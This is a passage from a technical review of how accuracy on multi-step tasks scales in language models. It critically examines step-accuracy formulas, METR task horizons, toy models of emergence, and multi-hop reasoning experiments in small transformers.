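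Sinha and colleagues had at most four model sizes per family, so they did not fit a scaling law to the horizons. They saw no sign that the gains from larger models were shrinking.

### Improving the steps without training on chains

If success on a chain depends on the accuracy of its steps, training on single steps should improve performance on whole chains. Wang, Li and colleagues tested this in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers. They generated problems in four symbolic systems, including a simplified Enigma machine and a Rubik's cube. Each system has a rule for combining two elements into one.

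Wang and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on 12,800 problems that each required a single combination, then tested them on 800 problems that required two to five. They posed each problem whole, and also one step at a time with the correct intermediate results supplied. They multiplied the accuracies on the separate steps to get a joint step accuracy, which they compared with accuracy on the whole problem.

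Before training, some of the Llama and Gemma models scored close to zero on both measures, while the Qwen models already did better on whole problems when they were more accurate on the steps. After training, the two measures rose and fell together in all three families. The paper reports correlations of 0.69 to 0.96 and concludes that joint step accuracy "strictly" governs success on the whole problem.

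That conclusion is too strong. A correlation shows that problems with higher joint step accuracy tend to have higher final-answer accuracy, but the two values need not be equal. If every chain succeeded exactly half as often as the product predicted, the correlation would still be perfect. The test also mixed short problems with long ones, which would produce some correlation under almost any explanation. The weak relation in the untrained Llama and Gemma models is not evidence against the formula, because nearly all their scores are zero, which leaves little variation to correlate.

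Success rates on some individual problems rose a lot after training. Wang and colleagues picked out the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training. Afterwards, the model had a success rate of at least 12.5% on 22.6% of these problems, and its average on that 22.6% was 60%. Its success rate on each of the others stayed below 12.5%.

The formula can account for such a jump without any new skill. Failing 128 times in a row is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, which on a five-step problem corresponds to a step accuracy of up to 47%. A success rate of 60% requires a step accuracy of 90%. A model could therefore go from failing all 128 attempts to succeeding 60% of the time by roughly doubling its accuracy on each step.

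Wang and colleagues describe the change as a sharp phase transition, but they measured success on these problems only before and after training, which cannot show whether the rise was sudden. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had mastered, and under the formula, a loss on one step can cancel gains on the others.

### Task horizons as a rough check

Longer and more realistic tasks seldom come with a list of steps. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

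Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length, as the amount of a radioactive substance does with each half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete only a quarter of all two-day tasks. This is Proposition 1 with minutes in place of steps, and it allows a check that needs no step count:

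$$\frac{H_{0.8}}{H_{0.5}}=\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx 0.32$$

The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon for every model, whatever its failure rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reports that 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

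Claude Opus 4.5 departed much further from a constant failure rate, with success falling much more gradually as tasks got longer than such a rate implies. In a post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gives the model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original set of tasks. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was about 0.09.

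One possible explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change over time. The curve's shape parameter, κ, is 1 if the rate is constant and below 1 if it declines. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. When κ is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon.

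These results persuaded Ord to abandon the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted that his model had been too pessimistic about tasks longer than the 50% horizon and too optimistic about shorter ones. With κ at 0.6, an agent completes 20% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, where a constant rate predicts 6%. It completes 74% of tasks a quarter as long as the horizon, where a constant rate predicts 84%.

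But a declining rate in the overall data does not mean that any agent grows more reliable during a task. Ord had already noted in a footnote to his first paper that some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on every task, with a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. The harder tasks bring its average success down to 80% at a length of 40 minutes, but the easier ones keep the average above 50% until about three hours. The ratio of the two lengths is 0.22, although the constant-rate model holds exactly on each task.

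METR's curve can arise in this way, because exponentially distributed failure rates produce a logistic curve here, just as exponentially distributed step difficulties do on a scaling curve. The ratio is then exactly 0.25, and a wider spread of difficulty would lower it further.

Difficulty varies greatly between tasks of similar length. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent using GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third. If every attempt had an even chance of success, six attempts at a task would all have the same outcome only about 3% of the time. Differences between tasks could therefore account for much of the low ratio, and the ratio alone cannot show whether errors within a task are independent.

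The way METR fits its curve also affects the ratio. In a post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the 80% horizon as

$$H_{0.8}=H_{0.5}\left(\frac14\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where β is the steepness of the fitted curve. A single number thus determines the whole ratio, and a few failures on very easy tasks can lower it by flattening the curve. Until March 2026, a mistake in the fitting procedure also made every curve slightly too flat, and the 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 dates from before the correction.

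Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon was still about 0.10 after the correction. When METR counted every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, which more than doubled the ratio, to at least 0.22. A separate, rough correction for errors in the task lengths raised the ratio to 0.17.

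According to METR's analysis, a fifth of individual human completion times are off by more than a factor of about three. For the enlarged task set, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the others. Errors in task length also flatten the curve relating length to success.

Even an accurate measure of how long a task takes a person would not show how many steps it has. An hour of work might consist of many quick operations or one difficult idea, and an agent may need fewer actions than a person. METR also excludes tasks that divide easily into separate parts, so a thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. The ratios make it unlikely that a single constant failure rate applies to all the tasks, but they are weak evidence about how errors accumulate within one chain.

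### Which way the formula errs

The formula is most reliable for short chains when p comes from tests of the same steps with correct inputs, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment. For longer chains, it can be too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on how researchers estimate p. Using the first step alone is likely to make it too optimistic, as it did for Qwen3-32B, while using complete runs can make it far too pessimistic, because they include the mistakes that follow a first error. Pooling easy and hard problems or ignoring a model's ability to repair its mistakes also makes the formula too pessimistic about long chains.

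Errors that become more frequent along the chain do not necessarily make a scaling curve more abrupt. If the step loss follows a power law and, in models of every size, is ten times as high on the hundredth step as on the first, the extra errors only delay the curve's rise, as extra steps would.

The width would change if larger models improved more on late steps than on early ones. A long chain's loss would then fall faster with scale than a short chain's, and deeper tasks could improve more abruptly as well as later. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments with corrected histories, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, which is consistent with this. But most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, so there were too few early errors to compare improvement on early and late steps.

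## Toy models in which skills are learned and then combined

The product formula takes the accuracy of each step as given. It does not explain how a model learns a step, or why a model that has learned two skills separately should be able to combine them. Researchers have studied both questions with toy models, simple settings in which they choose which skills exist and how those skills combine. None of the five models below varies the number of dependent steps while keeping everything else fixed, so most of what they imply about depth has to be inferred from their equations.

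### Drawing unseen combinations

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model to draw simple shapes. A diffusion model is a network that produces images by removing noise step by step. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. Three input bits specified the combination to draw. The 5,000 training images covered only four of the eight combinations: the large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in one respect (the large red triangle, the small red circle and the large blue circle). The researchers then prompted the model to draw the other four.

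They call the three properties concepts and draw the combinations as a concept graph, with a line between any two that differ in one concept. The concept distance between two combinations is the number of concepts in which they differ. The small red triangle is at distance 1 from the training set, because the training set includes a large red triangle. The small blue triangle is at distance 2, because it differs from every training image in at least two concepts.

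The model learned the nearer combinations first. It drew rough shapes and sizes by the fourth epoch (pass through the training data), but until about the tenth it drew nearly everything in red, the colour of three of the four training combinations. Blue appeared in the combinations at distance 1 around the 20th epoch, and the small blue triangle appeared suddenly around the 40th. When the researchers added background colour as a fourth concept, the combinations at distances 1, 2 and 3 improved in that order. The order was similar for photographs of faces, except that one combination at distance 1 improved before the training combinations.

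The researchers trained three simple classifiers to estimate the probabilities that a drawing had the right shape, colour and size. They defined accuracy as the product of the three probabilities. For the small blue triangle, this product rose suddenly, while a score that gave separate credit for each concept rose smoothly. Okawa and colleagues concluded that the ability emerges suddenly because it requires every concept at once. They proposed that the same effect partly explains emergence in large models, but warned against applying their findings to such models directly.

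The experiment supports this conclusion less than it seems to. Every drawing has a shape, a colour and a size, so the product has three factors at every concept distance. The delay between distance 1 and distance 2 therefore cannot come from multiplying more terms and must come from how the network learns.

Multiplication also doesn't explain much of the sudden rise at distance 2. Okawa and colleagues report that colour was the concept that limited the model. If shape and size accuracy are already close to 100%, the product roughly equals the colour accuracy. As colour accuracy rises from 0 to 100%, so does the product, while the average of the three accuracies rises from 67% to 100%. The average looks smoother because it starts at two-thirds, but both scores rise at the same time, and their speed depends on how quickly the model learns to draw blue.

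A single concept can also appear abruptly as the amount of data grows. The researchers varied the number of training images of one combination from 0 to 300 while keeping the number of concepts the same. The ability to change colour appeared after about ten images of the large blue circle, and the ability to change shape appeared only once the number of large red triangles passed a threshold.

To explain the role of composition, Okawa and colleagues also give a formula. Suppose a task needs n abilities, and in each time step the model has the same chance p of acquiring any ability it still lacks. If it never forgets one, the probability that it has all n by step t is

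$$P(n)=\left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

The time needed to reach a given probability grows roughly with the logarithm of n. The curves for larger n, which the paper describes as much sharper, are sharper only on a logarithmic time axis. There, the width of the rise from 10% to 90% shrinks from 1.34 decades for one ability to 0.89 for two and 0.73 for three, because the chance that an ability is still missing falls exponentially with time, faster than any power law. On a linear axis, the rise gets slightly slower, lasting 2.20, 2.59 and 2.74 times the average time needed to learn one ability. On both axes, the probability stays near zero for longer when there are more abilities.

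The formula assumes that an ability, once acquired, works in every combination, but this was not always true of the diffusion model. In one test, every small shape in the training set was a triangle, and when prompted for a small circle, the model drew a small triangle. Further training on the missing combinations did not fix this and sometimes erased concepts the model had already learned.

The concepts in these drawings also combine independently. A shape's colour does not depend on its size, so even a drawing with four concepts contains no chain of dependent steps. The experiment shows that less familiar combinations take longer to learn, but it does not test compositional depth.

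### A sudden skill without any combination

The late arrival of blue raises the question of why a single skill should improve suddenly. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) gives one answer, using a set of tasks called multitask sparse parity. In each task, a network receives a string of 32 bits and outputs whether three particular bits contain an odd or an even number of ones. The three bits differ from task to task, and a few additional bits indicate which task to solve. Each task counts as one skill. Some skills appear in the training data far more often than others, and the frequency f<sub>i</sub> of the i-th most common skill is proportional to i<sup>−(α+1)</sup>.

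In the simplified model, the strength of a skill is the product of two adjustable parameters, which stand for two layers of a network. As one grows, it speeds up the growth of the other, so the skill improves slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levels off. If R<sub>i</sub> is the skill's strength, S its full strength, η the learning rate and T the training time, then

$$\frac{R_i(T)}{S}=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{S}{R_i(0)}-1\right)e^{-2\eta f_iST}}$$

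This is a logistic curve in training time. The sudden rise comes from multiplying the network's layers together, rather than parts of the task, so a single skill is enough to produce it.

Frequency and time enter the formula only as a product, so a skill that is half as common takes twice as long to reach any given strength. If all skills start equally weak, their curves have the same shape on a logarithmic time axis and differ only in position. With α = 0.6, the fifth most common skill takes about 13 times as long to learn as the most common one. Skills that start weaker are learned more abruptly. A skill that starts at 1% of its full strength goes from 10% to 90% while training time grows by a factor of 2.8, and one that starts at 0.1% does so while training time grows by a factor of 1.9.

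The total loss can fall smoothly when there are many such skills. By time T, the network has learned the skills down to a rank of roughly T<sup>1/(α+1)</sup>. The combined share of the data made up by skills beyond rank k falls as k<sup>−α</sup>, so the remaining loss falls as T<sup>−α/(α+1)</sup>, a power law with an exponent of 0.375 for α = 0.6. Each new skill is rarer than the last, and learning it lowers the total loss only slightly. A smooth training loss is therefore no evidence that individual skills improve smoothly.

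The researchers tested the model against a two-layer network with five skills. They fitted one constant to a network trained on a single skill and used it to predict when all five would appear during training. They did the same for the amount of data, where a skill took about 800 examples, and for the width of the network, where a skill took about four hidden units. The model predicted well where each skill would appear, but it predicted the shapes of the learning curves less accurately. The network took longer than predicted to perfect a skill during training, and it improved more abruptly with more data than the formula allows. A transformer also learned its skills in the predicted order, and the times when they appeared were close to the predicted power law.

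The paper makes no prediction about depth. Most of its experiments use three relevant bits per skill, and its model leaves out interactions between skills. But one can extend its formula to a task that needs both the most common skill and the fifth most common. With α = 0.6 and the starting strengths above, the network would finish learning the common skill long before the rare skill's strength started to rise. The product of the two strengths would then follow the rare skill's curve almost exactly. Adding a rarer skill to a task therefore delays the task without sharpening its curve, and adding a more common one changes almost nothing. Multiplying the strengths can narrow the curve only if several skills are improving at the same time.

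### Skill tuples and the scale of a model

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, study what happens as developers increase the number of parameters and the amount of data together, whereas the parity tasks and the drawings mainly show how one network changes during training. They model text as a huge collection of passages, each requiring several skills drawn at random from a long list. A skill graph connects every passage to the skills it requires. For example, if a passage says that councillors refused some demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, the reader has to work out who "they" are and know something about causes, permits and demonstrations.

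Multiple-choice questions test whether a model understands a passage. The model's competence on a skill is its success rate on questions about passages that require that skill. Its competence on a tuple, a set of m skills used together, is its success rate on questions about passages that require all m skills.

Arora and Goyal start from the observed scaling laws rather than analysing how a network learns. In these laws, a model's excess loss, the part of its prediction loss that a perfect model would avoid, roughly halves each time parameters and data both grow tenfold. They also assume that errors on the questions rise and fall with the excess loss.

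To get from single skills to tuples, they join passages into groups of m and count a group as a failure if the model gets any question in it wrong. A group's failure rate is at most m times that of a single passage, so a model with 1/m of the loss fails no more often on groups than the original did on single passages. A group also uses m times as many skills as a single passage, and one can sort these into m-tuples. It follows that a model with loss δ/m has the same guaranteed competence on m-tuples as a model with loss δ has on single skills (their Corollary 13).

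According to the corollary, if a model is good at single skills, a model at 10 times the scale is at least as good at pairs of skills, one at 100 times the scale at sets of four, and one at 1,000 times the scale at sets of eight. The scale required for sets of m skills grows as about m<sup>3.3</sup>. A larger set shifts the curve to larger scales without changing its shape, as a longer chain of power-law steps does.

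However, the corollary gives only a lower bound on competence. Real models could master tuples earlier than it implies, and the bound does not determine the shape of the true curve.

Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". They write that performance on most tasks improves gradually as parameters and data grow, although the improvement can look like a quick transition on a logarithmic axis. In their theory, the largest tuple of skills that a model can handle at a given level of competence grows steadily as the loss falls, and there is no critical scale at which combining skills becomes possible.

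The theory implies that models can combine skills they have never seen together. In one example, a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at single skills, and a larger model trained on 10 trillion is good at most sets of eight skills. With 10,000 skills, there are about 10<sup>32</sup> ways to choose eight in order, so the training text can contain only a tiny fraction of them.

Increasing the number of skills that each training passage requires has the opposite effect. For a given loss, Arora and Goyal can then guarantee higher competence. Each failure involves more randomly chosen skills, so failures spread more evenly across skills, and fewer skills can have an error rate far above the average. The theory therefore predicts that models learn skills better from complex text than from simple text with the same scaling law. As far as Arora and Goyal knew, nobody had tested this prediction.

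The skills in a tuple have no order, and none uses the result of another. As with the drawings, we can learn more from the tuples about how many things a task needs at once than about how long a chain of dependent steps it contains.

### Percolation in an artificial language

In Arora and Goyal's theory, a model gets better at tuples of every size as its loss falls. But a threshold can appear if a model can combine two things only when its training data connects them. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) looked for such a threshold in a small transformer trained on an artificial language.

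The language has a grammar, which fixes the order of the parts of speech, and type constraints, which determine which words may appear together ("tall man" but not "tall telephone"). The main experiment used 900 entities, such as "man", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall" or "walk", divided into ten separate classes. Each entity had a random 15% of its class's properties. The transformer learned to write sentences freely, to put scrambled sentences back in order, and to write sentences containing given words. It was trained on new sentences at every step, so its training curve also shows how performance changes with the amount of data.

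The researchers call a capability emergent if it meets three conditions as data, compute or parameters grow:

- performance improves nonlinearly on a task that needs the capability;
- several tasks show such an improvement at the same time;
- the model acquires a structure underlying the data that is instrumental to the capability, and the capability improves as the model learns that structure.

The 2022 definition has no equivalent of the third condition. The omission matters because, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a sharp change in score alone cannot show whether a model has acquired a new internal mechanism.

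The transformer began to write grammatical sentences within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, just as its grammar first reached its best level, it learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, with accuracy rising suddenly from almost zero to almost 100%. Shortly afterwards, it improved sharply at unscrambling sentences and at writing sentences with given words. The training loss also dropped at these points, so strict scoring cannot fully explain the sudden improvements.

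Learning which descriptions fit which entities took much longer. Accuracy stayed slightly above 10%, about the level of random guessing among the ten classes, until roughly 10,000 steps. It then rose with the logarithm of the amount of data to 30–35%. Memorising the pairs seen so far would have given at most 20%, so the transformer must have been inferring pairs it had not seen.

Lubana and colleagues explain this last change with percolation theory, which describes when scattered links join into a large network. Each entity and property is a point, and a sentence that pairs an entity with a property links their points. If the data includes "man walks", "lawyer walks" and "tall man", a path leads from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "tall", so the model could infer that a lawyer may be tall. With few links, the points form many small clusters. Past a certain density of links, a large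 share of the points belong to a single cluster, and the model can infer most of the missing pairs.

If links appear at random, with |E| entities and |K| properties, the large cluster forms when the share of possible pairs that have a link reaches

$$p_c\simeq\frac{1}{\sqrt{|E|\,|K|}}$$

With 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the threshold is about 4,000 links out of 16.2 million possible pairs. Just above the threshold, the size of the cluster grows in proportion to p − p<sub>c</sub>. The predicted curve therefore has a corner and then climbs steadily, rather than jumping vertically, and the corner is sharper with more entities and properties.

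If the number of links grows in proportion to training time, performance should start to climb at a time proportional to the square root of the number of properties. When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties and divided training time by its square root, the climbs for descriptions started at the same point. For unscrambling descriptive sentences, this happened only with an exponent of 1.5 instead of 0.5. Four times as many properties would therefore delay the climb by a factor of two for descriptions and eight for unscrambling. With 1,800 entities, the exponent for unscrambling moved close to 2, while the one for descriptions stayed at 0.5. The researchers have no explanation for the larger exponents. Their theory fits descriptions, which involve one structure, but not unscrambling, which requires grammar and type constraints together.

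The threshold formula does not include depth, although depth appears earlier in the theory, where the number of rounds of inference needed to connect an entity with a property depends on the length of the shortest path between them. Connecting "lawyer" with "tall" takes one round, and longer paths take more. The formula assumes that the model can carry out any number of rounds. A model limited to a few rounds would need more links than the formula gives, because many paths are long when the large cluster has only just formed. The paper does not work out this case, which is the one relevant to multi-hop questions.

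### Skills that depend on other skills

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) uses the same idea of a large cluster but arranges skills in levels. A language model learns concepts from texts and basic skills from concepts. An advanced skill also requires several prerequisite skills from the level below. Two skills at the same level are linked if their concepts occur together often enough in the training data and the model already has all their prerequisites. Nayak and Varshney assume that a model can combine any two skills joined by a path of links, even if it was never trained on them together.

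Let c be the average number of links per skill at one level. The share γ of skills in the large cluster then satisfies

$$\gamma=1-e^{-c\gamma}$$

γ is zero until c reaches 1, and then it starts to rise. If a task needs m skills from that level, the model can do it whenever all m are in the cluster, so its accuracy is at least γ<sup>m</sup>.

If we treat this lower bound as the accuracy, we can calculate how m changes the accuracy curve. With one skill, accuracy reaches 10% at 1.05 links per skill and 90% at 2.56. With seven skills, the largest number in Nayak and Varshney's numerical examples, it reaches 10% at 1.77 links per skill and 90% at 4.27. In both cases, links per skill must increase by a factor of about 2.4 to raise accuracy from 10% to 90%. If the number of links grows as a power of model size, a seven-skill task therefore improves at a larger model size than a one-skill task,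 but about equally abruptly. In Nayak and Varshney's example, accuracy at a single level rises almost vertically, so the jump must come mainly from how fast links accumulate as the model grows.

The levels come closer to compositional depth than anything in the other four models, because a skill at level 3 depends on skills at level 2, which depend on skills at level 1. If each skill has σ prerequisites, a link between two skills requires 2σ skills from the level below, so its probability includes the factor γ<sup>2σ</sup>. A higher level therefore cannot rise sharply before the one beneath it does. While the lower level is still rising, this factor makes links at the higher level accumulate faster, which can sharpen the higher level's transition. Once the lower level is complete, the factor is close to 1 and no longer affects the curve.

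Nayak and Varshney do not isolate this effect. Their numerical examples have 100 levels with 1,000 skills each, but higher levels also require more evidence for every link, which alone would make higher skills come later. The number of different pairs of concepts that must occur together rises from about 1 at the bottom level to about 1,100 at the top.

Most real tasks draw on several levels, so their accuracy is an average of many steep curves. If the levels are spread around a single typical value, the average rises smoothly. If they fall into separate groups, it rises several times with plateaus in between. Nayak and Varshney trained no models to test this, and their theory is hard to refute with a benchmark curve because changing the mix of levels can produce a step, a smooth rise or a series of plateaus.

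In the table below, "later" and "sharper" refer to a logarithmic axis.

| Toy model | What it combines | Where the jump appears | Effect of more parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept graphs | Shape, colour and size, side by side | Training time; number of training images | Later and sharper in the formula; the experiment shows only that greater concept distance means later |
| Sparse parity | Nothing, since each skill stands alone | Training time, data and network width | No prediction; rarer skills come later and are equally abrupt in training time |
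| Skill tuples | Sets of skills used together | No jump; gradual improvement with scale | Later, with the same guaranteed curve |
| Percolation | Entities and properties | Amount of training data | Depth is absent from the threshold; more entities or properties mean later and sharper |
| Skill levels | Skills at one level, built on lower levels | Model size | More skills mean later and about equally abrupt; more levels mean later and possibly sharper |

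## Small transformers trained on chains of two, three and four facts

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, by Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), varies the number of dependent steps while keeping almost everything else the same, which the toy models do not do. The researchers invented 500 people and sorted them into five levels of 100. Each person has 20 relations, such as an instructor or a sponsor, each linking to a randomly chosen person one level up. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on all of these individual facts and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The models had to answer immediately, without writing out the people in between, which is called latent reasoning. The test questions used combinations of facts that were not in the training questions.

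A network can fail this test because it has too few layers, has seen too few composed examples (questions that join several facts), or has not trained for long enough. Any of these can keep accuracy very low until it rises suddenly, but compositional depth does not affect all three in the same way.

### Too few composed examples

The main network was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 12 layers. After training on 20,000 two-hop questions, it answered 99.9% of new ones correctly. After training on the same number of three-hop or four-hop questions, it scored close to the 1% expected from guessing among the 100 people on the right level.

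| Training questions | Three-hop accuracy (%) | Four-hop accuracy (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20,000 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 40,000 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 100,000 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| 200,000 | 94.6 | 3.7 |
| 400,000 | 100 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | – | 6.3 |
| 2,000,000 | – | 100 |

If 80% accuracy counts as success, three hops took ten times as many questions as two, and four hops took ten times as many as three. In a smaller dataset, with half as many people and relations, two, three and four hops took 4,000, 20,000 and 80,000 questions. Yao and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops. This is reasonable, but they tested only three depths and widely spaced amounts of data, and two hops might have needed fewer questions than the smallest number they tried.

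The number of possible questions grows even faster, by a factor of 20 per hop in the larger dataset. The successful training sets contained half of all two-hop questions, a quarter of three-hop questions and an eighth of four-hop questions.

Both rises in the table occur within a single doubling of the data, so both transitions are less than 0.30 decades wide. The measurements are too coarse to show which is narrower. An extra hop clearly delayed the onset by a factor of about ten, but there is no evidence that it made the rise more abrupt.

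Larger networks needed just as much data. On the smaller dataset, three sizes of GPT-2, from 124 to 774 million parameters, scored 9%, 10% and 11% after training on 40,000 four-hop questions, and 96% or more after training on 80,000. Accuracy plotted against model size would be almost flat in both cases. If a developer enlarged the model and the training set together, the added data would cause accuracy to jump at some point.

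To find out why deeper questions need so much data, Yao and colleagues kept four hops but fixed the first two relations, so every question started with the same two steps. With this change, 20,000 questions were enough, and the number required rose quickly as they allowed more relations in those positions. They attribute the need for data mainly to the number of possible combinations of relations, rather than to the number of facts in a chain. However, if the first two relations never change, a network can learn the first two hops as a single lookup, so the test may also have reduced the effective depth.

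The order of training also affected how much data the network needed. The researchers added 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions to the four-hop training set. When they mixed everything together from the start, the network still needed two million four-hop questions. With a curriculum that started with two-hop questions and added the deeper ones in stages, 100,000 were enough for 100% accuracy. For three hops, the curriculum cut the number needed from 200,000 to 40,000.

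The curriculum also made the rise less abrupt. Four-hop accuracy was 9% with 20,000 four-hop questions, 36% with 40,000 and 100% with 100,000, so the transition was roughly 0.3 to 0.7 decades wide. The 36% averages three runs with very different results, so single runs may have risen more steeply. Even so, tasks with the same k can have quite different curves depending on how the network is trained.

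Measurements inside the networks suggest a reason. Yao and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces a network's internal state at one layer with the state from a different question and measures how far the probability of the right answer falls. They paired questions that differed in only one person along the chain, which revealed the layers where the network relied on that person. In the four-hop network trained without a curriculum, the lookups for the first three people all appeared at around training step 17,000, whereas with a curriculum they appeared one after another.

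Finding the first person probably helps little until later layers can use the result. That would explain why the network without a curriculum made almost no progress for a long time and then learned the whole chain at once. This pattern is the best evidence in these experiments that composition itself can cause a jump. But the researchers tracked the lookups only in four-hop networks, so they could not compare how abrupt the change was at different depths.

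### Too few layers

Activation patching also showed that the network works through the chain from its lower layers to its upper ones. Changing the first person had the strongest effect in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and the later people followed in later layers. A network with too few layers should therefore run out of room. In a preliminary test on the smaller dataset, Yao and colleagues gave shallower networks enough questions for the 12-layer network to succeed and measured the following accuracies:

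| Layers | Two hops (%) | Three hops (%) | Four hops (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 31 | 13 | 25 |
| 3 | 96 | 55 | 38 |
| 4 | 97 | 100 | 83 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 95 |

For two hops, networks needed three layers to exceed 90% accuracy, and each added hop required one more layer. The steepest gain between neighbouring networks was 65 percentage points for two hops and 45 for both three and four hops. On a logarithmic axis, going from two layers to three is a larger step than going from three to four, and all these gains come to between 360 and 370 points per tenfold increase in layers. Here too, adding hops delayed the rise but did not make it sharper.

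Yao and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of layers L:

$$L\ge\frac{k}{8\,b\,d\,H}$$

Here d is the width of the network, b is the number of bits in each internal number, and H is the number of attention heads per layer. Attention heads carry information from one word to another. The proof treats the question as a message between two people. A transformer reads from left to right, so in "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" it processes the relations before it reaches the name.

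The last four tokens, which start with the name, can draw on that work only through the attention heads. The proof assumes that the heads' attention does not depend on the name, so the heads can pass on at most 4LbdH bits. Those bits must specify where the chain leads from every possible starting person. The researchers construct two relations that can form at least 1.5<sup>k</sup> different chains of length k. Telling these chains apart takes more than k/2 bits, and the bound follows.

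The bound is much too weak to explain the experiment. For GPT-2 small, with 12 heads, a width of 768 and 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the theorem would require a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. The need for one extra layer per hop comes from how these networks learn to solve the task, and the theorem does not rule out a shallower solution.

In principle, extra width can make up for missing layers, but a lot of it is needed. The constructions in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) answer k-hop questions without written steps, but they need either very wide feed-forward layers or internal vectors whose size grows exponentially with k. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) compares how networks performed on logical deduction when they answered directly and when they wrote out their reasoning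 first. Extra attention heads did not close the gap within the training time allowed, and the networks needed more layers.

### Too little training time

Yao and colleagues trained their networks for 20,000 or 40,000 steps. An earlier experiment suggests that some of the networks that failed might have succeeded with more training. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop facts. By step 14,000 it had memorised over 99% of the training data, but its accuracy on new two-hop combinations had never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy kept improving and approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps.

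Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. The rise was late but not necessarily abrupt on a logarithmic axis, where a factor of 50 spans 1.7 orders of magnitude, although grokking can look like a sudden leap.

The length of the delay depended on the ratio of composed facts to single facts in the training data, which was 7.2 in the run above. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished memorising the training set. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the whole dataset at a constant ratio, the network needed about as many passes through the data as before. Larger networks needed fewer steps but otherwise behaved similarly. According to a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Opening the Black Box*, ordinary text often contains too few connected facts to trigger the change, though adding synthetic composed facts can raise the ratio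 enough.

Wang and colleagues explain the ratio's effect by how much a network has to store. Their network had to store about 314,000 single and composed facts to memorise everything, but at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000, to combine facts properly. Networks learn the memorised solution first, but training includes a penalty on large weights (weight decay) that gradually favours the solution that needs less storage. A higher ratio increases the storage needed for memorising and leaves the storage needed for combining almost unchanged. Stronger weight decay also shortened the delay, as expected under this explanation.

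The network needs two copies because it works in two stages. Its lower layers look up the first fact and produce the bridge entity by layer 5, and its upper layers use that entity to look up the second fact. When memorisation ended, Wang and colleagues could already read the bridge entity from layer 5, but it had little influence on the answer. The second lookup formed gradually in the upper layers during the long delay.

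The storage argument also applies to longer chains. A network that makes k hops this way needs up to k copies of each fact, so combining facts takes less storage than memorising the answers once there are more than k − 1 composed examples per fact. That threshold is 1, 2 and 3 for two, three and four hops, but the ratios that led to success in the larger dataset of Yao and colleagues were 2, 20 and 200. Storage alone is therefore unlikely to explain the exponential growth. Longer chains of lookups are probably also harder to discover during training, which fits the success of the curriculum.

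The data requirement and the delay are also hard to separate. A training set that seems too small after 40,000 steps might be sufficient after two million. None of these studies both varied k while holding the ratio constant and trained every network until it stopped improving, so the effect of depth on the delay remains unknown.

### Facts that never appeared in a chain

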